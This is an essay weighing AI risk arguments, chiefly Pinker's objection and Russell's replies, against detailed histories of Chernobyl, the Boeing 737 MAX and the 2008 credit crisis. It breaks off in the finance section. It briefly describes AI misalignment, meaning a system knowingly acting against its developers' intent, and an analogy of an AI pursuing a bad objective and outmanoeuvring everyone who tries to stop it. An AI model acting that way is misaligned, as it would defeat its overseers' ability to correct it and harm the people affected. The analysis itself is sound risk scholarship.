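# Catastrophes caused by highly competent human experts and institutions

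## What is the argument from expert-made disasters meant to show?

Skilled and well-informed people have caused some of the worst accidents on record. A Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 during a safety test. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. Chemists put lead into gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, and doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women. In 2008, a financial system full of highly trained analysts nearly collapsed. Sociologists, engineers and historians have studied such cases for decades, mostly to help prevent others.

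Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also cite these cases against the view that an AI system more capable than people would be too capable to cause a catastrophe by mistake. How strongly the cases count against that view depends on exactly what its defenders claim and on what "capable" means.

### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses two fears about AI. The first is that a clever machine will want to dominate people. He rejects it, arguing that goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The second is that an AI will do harm by accident, pursuing a goal people gave it with no regard for anything else. For example, it might flood a town because it was told to hold the water behind a dam at a set level,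 or put everyone on a dopamine drip because it was told to make people happy.

Pinker calls these accident stories "self-refuting" because they need two premises that he finds absurd. The first is that the designers would be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so dim that it would "wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so he thinks a system that failed at them would not be intelligent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous, quotes a version about the designers alone, who would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless engineers.

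He also has an empirical argument. Over the twentieth century, governments and engineers used accident statistics to redesign machines and rewrite rules, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95 percent from their peaks. He asks why people with that record would give an untested machine control of the physical world.

Pinker debated the matter in 2020 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in a conversation that the Future of Life Institute published. He gave the example of car designers, who do not aim only for speed but also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. The example helps him less than it seems to, because the brakes that protect the driver were there from the start, while the converters that protect whoever breathes the exhaust were not. Carmakers fitted converters widely only in the 1970s, when governments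 began to limit emissions, after more than half a century of selling cars.

### The reply

The argument is meant to show that the mixture of brilliance and blunder Pinker thinks absurd has already occurred several times, because people who could build reactors and airliners have also caused disasters with them. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart about 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing everyone aboard. They write that NASA had the best scientists and engineers in the world and, with a schoolteacher on board and millions of children watching, could hardly have wanted a success more. They conclude that accidents can happen "even with the best expertise and intentions". Their other examples include Chernobyl, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and a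 leak of anthrax spores from a Soviet military laboratory that same year, which killed at least 66 people. They also list products, including CFCs and thalidomide, whose harm came to light only after wide use.

The details of these disasters support the lesson less well than the list does. By their own account, an inadequately prepared night crew mishandled the Chernobyl test, and poor maintenance and a failure of procedure let the anthrax out. A sceptic can say that these are simply cases of incompetence, and in the 2020 conversation Pinker put Chernobyl down to "Soviet bungling". Russell answered with Fukushima, the Japanese plant where reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. He said that one might blame Chernobyl on corruption and cut corners, but nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety. He asserted this about Japan without arguing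 for it. Pinker held that the people who died at Fukushima died in a botched evacuation and not from the nuclear accident. Even on that reading, the authorities of a rich and technically advanced country mishandled the evacuation.

Pinker and Russell also drew opposite lessons from what followed Chernobyl. Pinker argued that the accident killed few people compared with the number who die from burning fossil fuels, and that the real catastrophe was the fear that kept countries from building more reactors. Russell agreed that the world lost a great benefit, but he blamed the loss on the nuclear industry for paying too little attention to the risk.

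Pinker's objection relies heavily on testing, and Russell gave two examples on that point. The first was Intel, which ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits. (Russell recalled a multiplication fault, but the famous one was in division.) The second was an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it on a global scale. Russell asked whether maximising clicks counted. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. The transcript contains only Russell's account of this exchange, but if he reports it fairly, Facebook's engineers had done what LeCun thought only the very stupid would do.

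These examples all concern people and the organisations they work in, so they bear directly on Pinker's claims about the designers of AI, who will also be people and organisations. Hendrycks and colleagues use them this way, as a warning to the companies that build AI. The examples bear on Pinker's claims about the AI itself only by analogy, and that analogy needs its own argument. Russell offered the beginnings of one, which he credits to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. On this view, the fossil fuel industry is like an AI system that pursues a badly chosen objective, something like discounted profits, ignores the rest of what people care about, and has outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker thought it was simpler to say that people like energy, fossil fuels are the handiest source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Even if he is right, a very capable organisation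 can do enormous harm without making an elementary blunder when the harm falls on people other than those who decide, which economists call an externality.

Pinker's contradiction also looks sharpest when the AI is all-powerful. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that writers make the AI in their stories formidable because they want to convince sceptics, and so assume that humanity defends itself competently. A much less impressive AI might be enough against a careless civilisation, and there is nothing paradoxical about a moderately capable system that makes mistakes.

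### What "competent" covers

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Pinker first defines it as the ability to "deploy novel means to attain a goal", which leaves open what the goal is and what happens along the way. Later in the essay, he also includes satisfying conflicting goals and reading people's intentions correctly. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". The complaint has some merit, because an agent can balance all of its own goals perfectly even if those goals leave out somebody else's interests.

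Competence here means the skill and knowledge to achieve what one sets out to do in a domain. It need not include foreseeing every side effect. If it did, anyone who caused a disaster would be incompetent by definition, and no case could count against Pinker.

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale: many deaths, lasting damage to a region or the planet, or the breakdown of a system that millions depend on. This definition excludes some of the most studied accidents, such as Challenger, which killed seven people, and Three Mile Island, which, as Pinker points out, killed nobody. These accidents may still teach a good deal about how experts go wrong.

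An accident here means harm that nobody intended, whether or not someone knew of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for harm done without realising the consequences, and separates it from misuse, where people do harm on purpose, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. The wider definition is more useful here because it includes cases where somebody knew of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss two corporate examples in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers, they write, knew about the flaws in the flight control system behind the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and played them down. Both companies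 were, and still are, giants in highly competitive industries. Going ahead despite a known and serious risk to others is recklessness. Disasters caused by recklessness are evidence that skilled people can lack care, but not that they can fail to know about the risk.

Experts sometimes harm themselves too. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded gasoline, who gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. Indifference to strangers cannot fully explain his case.

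When people call an organisation competent they usually credit it with several abilities at once, and these can come apart:

- **Achieving the goal.** The chemists who developed CFCs made refrigerants that worked very well, and did not foresee that they would deplete the ozone layer.
- **Foreseeing side effects.** People warned about the effects of burning fossil fuels a hundred years ago, Russell notes, and were in no position to change anything.
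- **Managing hazards**, which means keeping a danger from turning into harm. An aviation authority can ground an airliner after a crash that it failed to foresee, and it could not have built the airliner itself.

An organisation can also have two of the abilities and lack the third. The US Air Force could build intercontinental missiles, and it foresaw the danger of an unauthorised launch and fitted locks. But according to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, it kept the unlocking codes set to all zeros until 1977.

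Pinker's own account of knowledge implies that such gaps are likely. He argues that real intelligent systems learn about the world one domain at a time, by engaging with it, so an expert in engines is not automatically an expert in how exhaust affects children.

### Three claims that the disasters could support

The weakest claim is one of possibility: competent agents can cause a catastrophe by accident. Calling this idea "self-refuting" means that it contains a contradiction, and a single true case is enough to answer that charge. The people involved must have had the relevant skill, the harm must have been catastrophic, and nobody can have intended it. To argue against the claim, a critic would have to show that every proposed case fails one of these conditions, as Pinker tries to do with Chernobyl. But showing that such a catastrophe is possible achieves little. Pinker himself granted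 in 2020 that no system has zero risk, and a single example doesn't refute someone who retreats from "impossible" to "very unlikely".

The claim that competent agents cause catastrophes often enough to matter is harder to establish. A list of disasters cannot show this, however long it is, because it omits the occasions on which no disaster happened. Showing it requires the base rate, which is how often catastrophes happen among all the occasions on which they could have. Even a low rate can matter when there are many occasions. If each of 100 independent undertakings has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent.

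Hendrycks and colleagues supply some of the evidence against the frequency claim. They note that certain organisations run nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control for long periods without a catastrophe, and they credit habits that other organisations could copy. Pinker's falling death rates also count against the claim, but they mostly reflect small, frequent accidents, and engineers lowered them by learning from a great many deaths. That method is much less useful where the first accident is already a catastrophe.

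It would also help to know whether more competent institutions have fewer catastrophes than less competent ones doing the same work. If they have far fewer, extrapolating to a system more capable than any of them supports Pinker's view. The comparison is difficult because competence also affects what work people take on. Only very capable people can build a reactor, so skill may make an accident less likely in any given undertaking while increasing the harm an accident can do.

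The most ambitious claim is that whatever caused these disasters would still operate in superhuman AI, meaning a system more capable than the best human experts across most intellectual tasks. True cases and base rates can't establish this on their own. It also requires identifying the causes and judging which of them greater ability would remove. Better training can fix a night crew's poor preparation. But greater skill may not remove ignorance of how a new kind of system behaves before anyone has run one, or the problem of harm that falls on outsiders. Findings that the same failure recurs among the best trained and best informed would support the claim. It would be weaker if disasters became steadily rarer as skill and information increased, or if the causes turned out to be fatigue, rank, careers and other features of human working life that a machine might lack.

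Pinker concedes more to the transfer claim than his objection suggests. He told Russell that any real attempt at a superintelligent system would probably display "various forms of error and stupidity", since the system could learn about the physical world only by experiment and only as fast as the world allows. He took this as a reason not to put such a system in charge of anything important. His confidence therefore rests largely on the good sense of the people who build and deploy AI, and the record of human disasters is most relevant to that part of his argument.

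## What did the experts know before Chernobyl and the 737 MAX crashes?

Pinker blamed Chernobyl on "Soviet bungling", which is close to the official Soviet explanation of 1986, that the operators destroyed the reactor by breaking a series of rules. By 1992 the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had withdrawn much of that explanation. Its revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, describes how Soviet engineers found the reactor's worst faults years before the accident and left them in place. The Boeing 737 MAX has a similar history. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, write that in such cases "the risks and hazards were well-known beforehand but not acted upon". That is true of the separate facts in both cases, but it is much less clear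 that anybody had put them together.

### How the reactor could run away

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which water flows through tubes that hold uranium fuel and are set in a large block of graphite. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons, which the graphite slows so that they can split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators raise them to increase power and lower them to reduce it.

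Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from steady. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, reactivity is ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is zero at constant power. A small fraction of the neutrons, β, about half a percent, emerges seconds late, which gives people and machines time to respond. Once reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction grows even without the late neutrons, and power rises roughly as e<sup>(ρ − β)t/Λ</sup>, where Λ is the time between generations, a millisecond or less in a graphite reactor. At a reactivity of 2β, power would almost triple every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds until heat in the fuel or some other effect limited the growth.

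In many other reactors the water slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, so more steam means more reactivity, which produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means steam bubbles. The effect was small or even negative with fresh fuel, but large once the reactor had been running for a while. According to INSAG-7, losing all the water at that stage would have added reactivity of four to five times β.

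Xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel, absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady high power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. When power drops, xenon builds up for several hours, and operators must pull out control rods to maintain power. With few rods left in the core, water absorbs a larger share of the neutrons, so turning it to steam has a larger effect on the reaction. The plant's instructions required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 standard rods in the core. The number of equivalent rods in the core is called the operating reactivity margin.

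The shutdown system should have protected the reactor against all this, but the rods had a flaw. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel while the rod was raised. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly grew stronger. Engineers call this a positive scram, where "scram" means an emergency shutdown. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

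### The test of 26 April 1986

The crew of Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine spinning down after a power cut could briefly drive the cooling pumps. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident*, an industry account, the plant had tried this the year before, but the power faded too quickly, so the engineers had new voltage regulators to test. A Soviet commission later pointed out that the test should have been done when the unit was commissioned. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without it.

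The main events ran as follows:

- On 25 April the operators lowered the power ahead of a routine shutdown. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for more electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10 while xenon built up.
- At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between control systems, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of full output.
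- By about 01:00 the operators had brought it back to 200 megawatts, well short of the 700 that the plan called for, and only by withdrawing almost all the rods. Later calculations put the margin at about eight rods. The staff changed the plan on the spot and went ahead.
- All eight main pumps were now running. The water entered the core close to boiling, so a small disturbance could produce a lot of steam.
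- At 01:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine. The four pumps it was driving slowed down and steam increased in the core.
- At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods started down. Power surged within seconds and fuel channels burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels. Many more failed, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tore the remaining channels apart.

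Nobody knows for certain what began the surge. The IAEA group thought that steam added some reactivity first and that the descending rods probably then added the decisive amount. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed part of this account in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, denying that the heavy pumping had brought the incoming water close to boiling. He had a personal interest in the matter, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp. The group argued that the exact trigger mattered little, because a failed pump or a broken channel could have set off almost the same accident.

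### What Soviet engineers already knew

Much of the evidence about Chernobyl comes from a 1991 report by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg. The IAEA reprinted the report with INSAG-7. A regulator has reason to blame designers, but the commission also criticised the regulators and cited dated design documents that others could check.

The designers had expected that a complete loss of water would first add about 2β of reactivity and then reduce it below zero, shutting the reactor down. From 1973 onwards, measurements at Leningrad and then at Chernobyl showed that the void coefficient climbed to around +5β as the fuel aged. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 also showed that the reactor would run away if it lost its water. The designers responded with richer fuel and a new automatic control system, but after enough fuel use the coefficient returned to nearly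 the same value. They could have kept it lower by using up less of each fuel load, at a higher cost. The commission found no calculations or experiments for power levels below half of full output, where the accident happened, and no rule against running there. Part of the reason was that Soviet computers were outdated, and programs able to model changes in the whole core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident.

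On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at Leningrad Unit 1 and the plant released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but a ministry commission that met the following year understood that the reactor's design was responsible. The ministry did not tell the managers of the RBMK plants why the channel had failed. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science of the RBMK, said the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system, but no RBMK had one by 1986. After the Chernobyl accident, engineers designed such a system, which drives its rods into the core in 2.5 seconds.

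Physicists measured the positive scram in November and December 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl Unit 4, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous, warned that a shutdown from half power might add reactivity, and predicted that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the control rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely.

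The chief designer's organisation wrote to every RBMK plant that it intended to restrict full withdrawal of the control rods. It suggested that no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods be fully withdrawn, but never imposed this limit. The commission noted that even this limit would have allowed the margin to fall to between three and five rods, far below the required 15. Most of the engineers involved apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

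The design institute also had most of the theory. In 1980 it listed the factors that affected the reactor's safety, including that the void coefficient becomes more positive as the margin falls and that the power distribution can become badly distorted at low power. Within a month and a half of the accident, the authorities announced remedies: extra absorbers in the core, a higher minimum margin, and rods that always stayed at least 1.2 metres in. The commission took this speed as evidence that the designers already understood what was wrong. But it also concluded that they had never calculated how bad the consequences could be, and did not understand that the faults "could lead to a disaster". The record supports both findings, since the engineers had identified and measured the faults but had not estimated their combined effect.

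### How the official explanation changed

Soviet experts presented their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, followed within weeks and largely accepted it. The foreign experts found the explanation plausible and did not look for others, and the Soviet delegation did not tell them about the flaw in the control rods. Western analysts found the flaw themselves when they could not reproduce the published power surge from steam alone and looked for an additional mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect publicly in 1987.

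The two reports differ on several points of fact:

| Point | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Against the rules | No rule existed, though one should have |
| Isolating the emergency cooling | Against the rules | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure required the block at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
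| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Cause unknown, possibly a faulty control system |
| Too few rods in the core | Against the rules | Against the rules, and more dangerous than the group had realised in 1986 |
| Emergency rods | Too slow | Too slow, and probably a decisive cause |

INSAG-7, a report by an IAEA group, still judged the operators' most important actions to be badly mistaken, above all the decision to change the test while the reactor was in an unplanned state. But it explained more of what they had to work with. The computer that calculated the reactivity margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes, and became unreliable during the test. The operators thought the margin existed to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that a low margin made the reactor more explosive and the emergency rods harmful. Soviet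 psychologists who studied the staff found them fairly typical of staff at the country's nuclear plants.

This weakens the "bungling" explanation but doesn't rule it out. A more cautious crew would have stopped at 30 megawatts. But the crew's last action was the correct response to trouble in any reactor, and in this one it probably caused the explosion. The physicists and designers were best placed to prevent that. In 1987 the court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each, but no designer stood trial.

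### How many people Chernobyl killed

Estimates of the Chernobyl death toll run from about thirty to many tens of thousands, mainly because some count only known deaths while others estimate deaths from the calculated risk of radiation exposure. Two workers died within hours of the explosion, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness in 1986. By 2005, doctors had also attributed about 15 deaths to thyroid cancer in people who took in radioactive iodine as children.

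The larger figures are projections of cancer deaths over a lifetime. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among some 600,000 of the most exposed people. The World Health Organization then added about 5,000 among millions of people living in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. A team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace's estimate was more than 90,000.

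These projections differ partly in how many people they include and partly in how they treat very small doses. Most assume that risk is proportional to dose with no safe threshold, so a tiny risk multiplied by hundreds of millions of people gives thousands of deaths. Epidemiologists cannot check this directly, because among 600,000 people well over 100,000 would die of cancer anyway, and 4,000 more are hard to detect. Judged only by confirmed deaths, Chernobyl is a smaller disaster than its reputation suggests, as Pinker argued. It is still a catastrophe, because it contaminated a region for generations and the authorities moved some 350,000 people out of their homes.

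### Why Boeing added MCAS

Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, the 737 MAX came from a commercial manufacturer overseen by a respected regulator, in an industry with an excellent safety record. Boeing designed it in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo, fitting larger, more efficient engines to an airframe that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. The engines sat further forward and higher than on earlier models. At steep angles to the oncoming air, they produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up, so the control column felt too light as the airplane neared a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift.

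Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air), MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who investigated the airplane for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its judgements of motive need some caution because they come from one party's staff. But it quotes internal emails and transcribed interviews, so its account of who knew what doesn't rest only on the staff's opinion.

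In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors detected both a high angle of attack and the force of a hard manoeuvre. Flight tests then showed a similar handling problem at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabilizer's remaining travel in that direction, and removed the requirement for a hard manoeuvre. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

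The airplane carried two such sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any given flight. In a separate fact sheet, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said that relying on one sensor was contrary to long-standing engineering principles and to an FAA requirement. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited MCAS's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, as evidence for regulators, although the tanker's version compared two sensors.

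Regulators do not accept a design in which a single fault can be catastrophic, so MCAS could rely on one sensor only if pilots could manage a false activation. Designers rank failures by their effects, and Boeing ranked a false activation in normal flight as "major", a much milder category than "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it. FAA guidance assumes that they do so within four seconds.

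Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company ever gave it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

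The design of MCAS depended on pilots reacting quickly, but they did not know the system existed. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move crews from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required that training, or between $200 million and nearly $400 million across Southwest's firm orders and options. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave it out of the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee's staff could not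 establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Several people at Boeing came close to identifying the problem. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. He was one of the company's authorized representatives, employees who check its work for the FAA. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised the danger of false sensor readings, but colleagues discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot might over time find the stabilizer badly out of position, which is roughly what happened on both flights that crashed.

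### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the use of the switches. The following morning another crew flew the airplane out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to hold it up. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

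In their final report, published in October 2019, Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the missing information in the manuals, the faulty repair and the incomplete entry in the maintenance log. Some commentators instead blamed the airline and its pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The Denpasar flight can support either side, because its crew survived the fault but an extra pilot found the solution.

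The FAA responded on 7 November 2018 with an emergency directive telling pilots how to handle a stabilizer that moves on its own. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing named in a message to airlines a few days later. In early December FAA staff used the agency's standard risk method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not changed, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The agency judged the risk acceptable for the time Boeing needed to prepare new software and let the airplane keep flying.

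The estimate of 15 crashes was too optimistic. The analysis assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 airplanes. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one in every 9,600 airplane-years. The few hundred MAXs in service flew a little over 100 airplane-years in the months between the two crashes, so at that rate the chance of another crash in that time would have been around 1 percent. The assumption about crews also fit the evidence poorly. By December 2018, false sensor readings were known to have triggered MCAS on two flights. One crashed, and the other survived with a third pilot's help.

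On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor failed almost at once. MCAS activated four times. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, as the directive instructed, but the engines were still near takeoff thrust and the airplane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The airplane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

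Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew's performance. It also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian report blamed an electrical fault. The dispute affects how much blame belongs to the pilots, but makes little difference to how to judge MCAS's design, since birds strike sensors often enough that designers should plan for it.

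In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of it as a criminal fine. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot and the only individual prosecutors charged. The government said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then agreed not to prosecute, in a deal worth about $1.1 billion. The judge criticised the terms but dismissed the case in November 2025, and relatives of the victims appealed. No trial has decided whether the company acted recklessly.

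### Who held which facts

At Chernobyl, knowledge of the faults was mostly in Moscow and Leningrad, and responsibility for avoiding them was in the control room.

| Fact | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam could add about 5β of reactivity | The design institute and the Kurchatov Institute | Everyone, for power levels below half |
| The design caused the Leningrad accident of 1975 | The ministry's commission of 1976 | The managers and operators of other RBMK plants |
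| The emergency rods could add reactivity | The designers, the startup physicists of 1983 and, by letter, the managements of the plants | The operators on shift |
| A low margin made the void coefficient worse | The design institute, by 1980 | The operators |
| The margin when the test began | Nobody | The operators, who had no reliable reading |

To connect these facts, the Soviet designers needed to ask what the emergency rods would do at low power, with almost every rod out and the core full of xenon. The institute's own 1980 list and the 1983 measurements together pointed to that combination. The designers' programs may not have been capable of a full calculation, but they could still have sent a telegram requiring every rod to be kept partly inserted. They also needed to tell the operators why the margin mattered, because operators who believe a limit exists to keep the power evenly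 distributed will treat breaking it as an inconvenience.

Boeing had better computers than Chernobyl's designers. It could also run a cheaper experiment by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and feeding them a false sensor reading with all the alarms sounding. The relevant facts were scattered across Boeing and its regulator.

| Fact | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond | Boeing engineers and test pilots, and at least four authorized representatives | The chief project engineer, the FAA, the airlines |
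| MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees | The engineers and the managers who approved it | The FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual |
| MCAS relied on one sensor and could repeat | The engineers who worked on it | The chief project engineer |
| A cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing, from August 2017, and its software supplier | The FAA, the airlines and the pilots, until after the first crash |
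| MCAS existed | Boeing and the FAA | The pilots, until after the first crash |

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Boeing's managers knew of the flaws and played them down. Their account fits parts of the record, such as the broken alert and the effort to avoid training, better than it fits the decision that made MCAS lethal.

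The committee's staff found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after the redesign, so no safety analysis after March 2016 considered the larger movement, the single sensor, the repeated activation and the test pilot's slow response together. If Boeing had done that analysis, the test pilot's judgment of "catastrophic" would have applied to a failure that one sensor could cause, which the certification rules do not allow, and Boeing would have had to connect the second sensor already on the airplane.

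## Why did the financial experts of 2008 misjudge the risk?

The banks that nearly collapsed in 2008 had detailed records of the products they were selling, down to the credit scores behind the loans, whereas Boeing's engineers had to guess how airline crews would react to MCAS. The banks still lost enormous sums on these products. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the financial system's losses at $1.4 trillion. The largest single category, $290 billion, came from a product little known outside finance, the ABS CDO. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, judged that without huge government intervention the losses would most likely have caused an economic catastrophe on the scale of the Great Depression.

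### From mortgages to AAA

In the years before the crisis, American lenders sold many of the mortgages they made. An investment bank bought a couple of thousand, pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Pooling does not make the average loan safer, so the bank also divided the claims into ranked layers, or tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche took the losses until it was worth nothing, and then the next one up took them.

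Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19 percent of the time and the senior claim 1 percent.

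The three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade debt downwards from AAA, which means almost no risk of default. They gave AAA to the top tranches of mortgage pools, and they had good reason to. In a pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, the lower tranches often made up more than 20 percent of the value. A lender who forecloses recovers about half of the loan. So 40 percent of the borrowers could lose their homes before anyone in the AAA tranche lost a dollar, as the economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) point out in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

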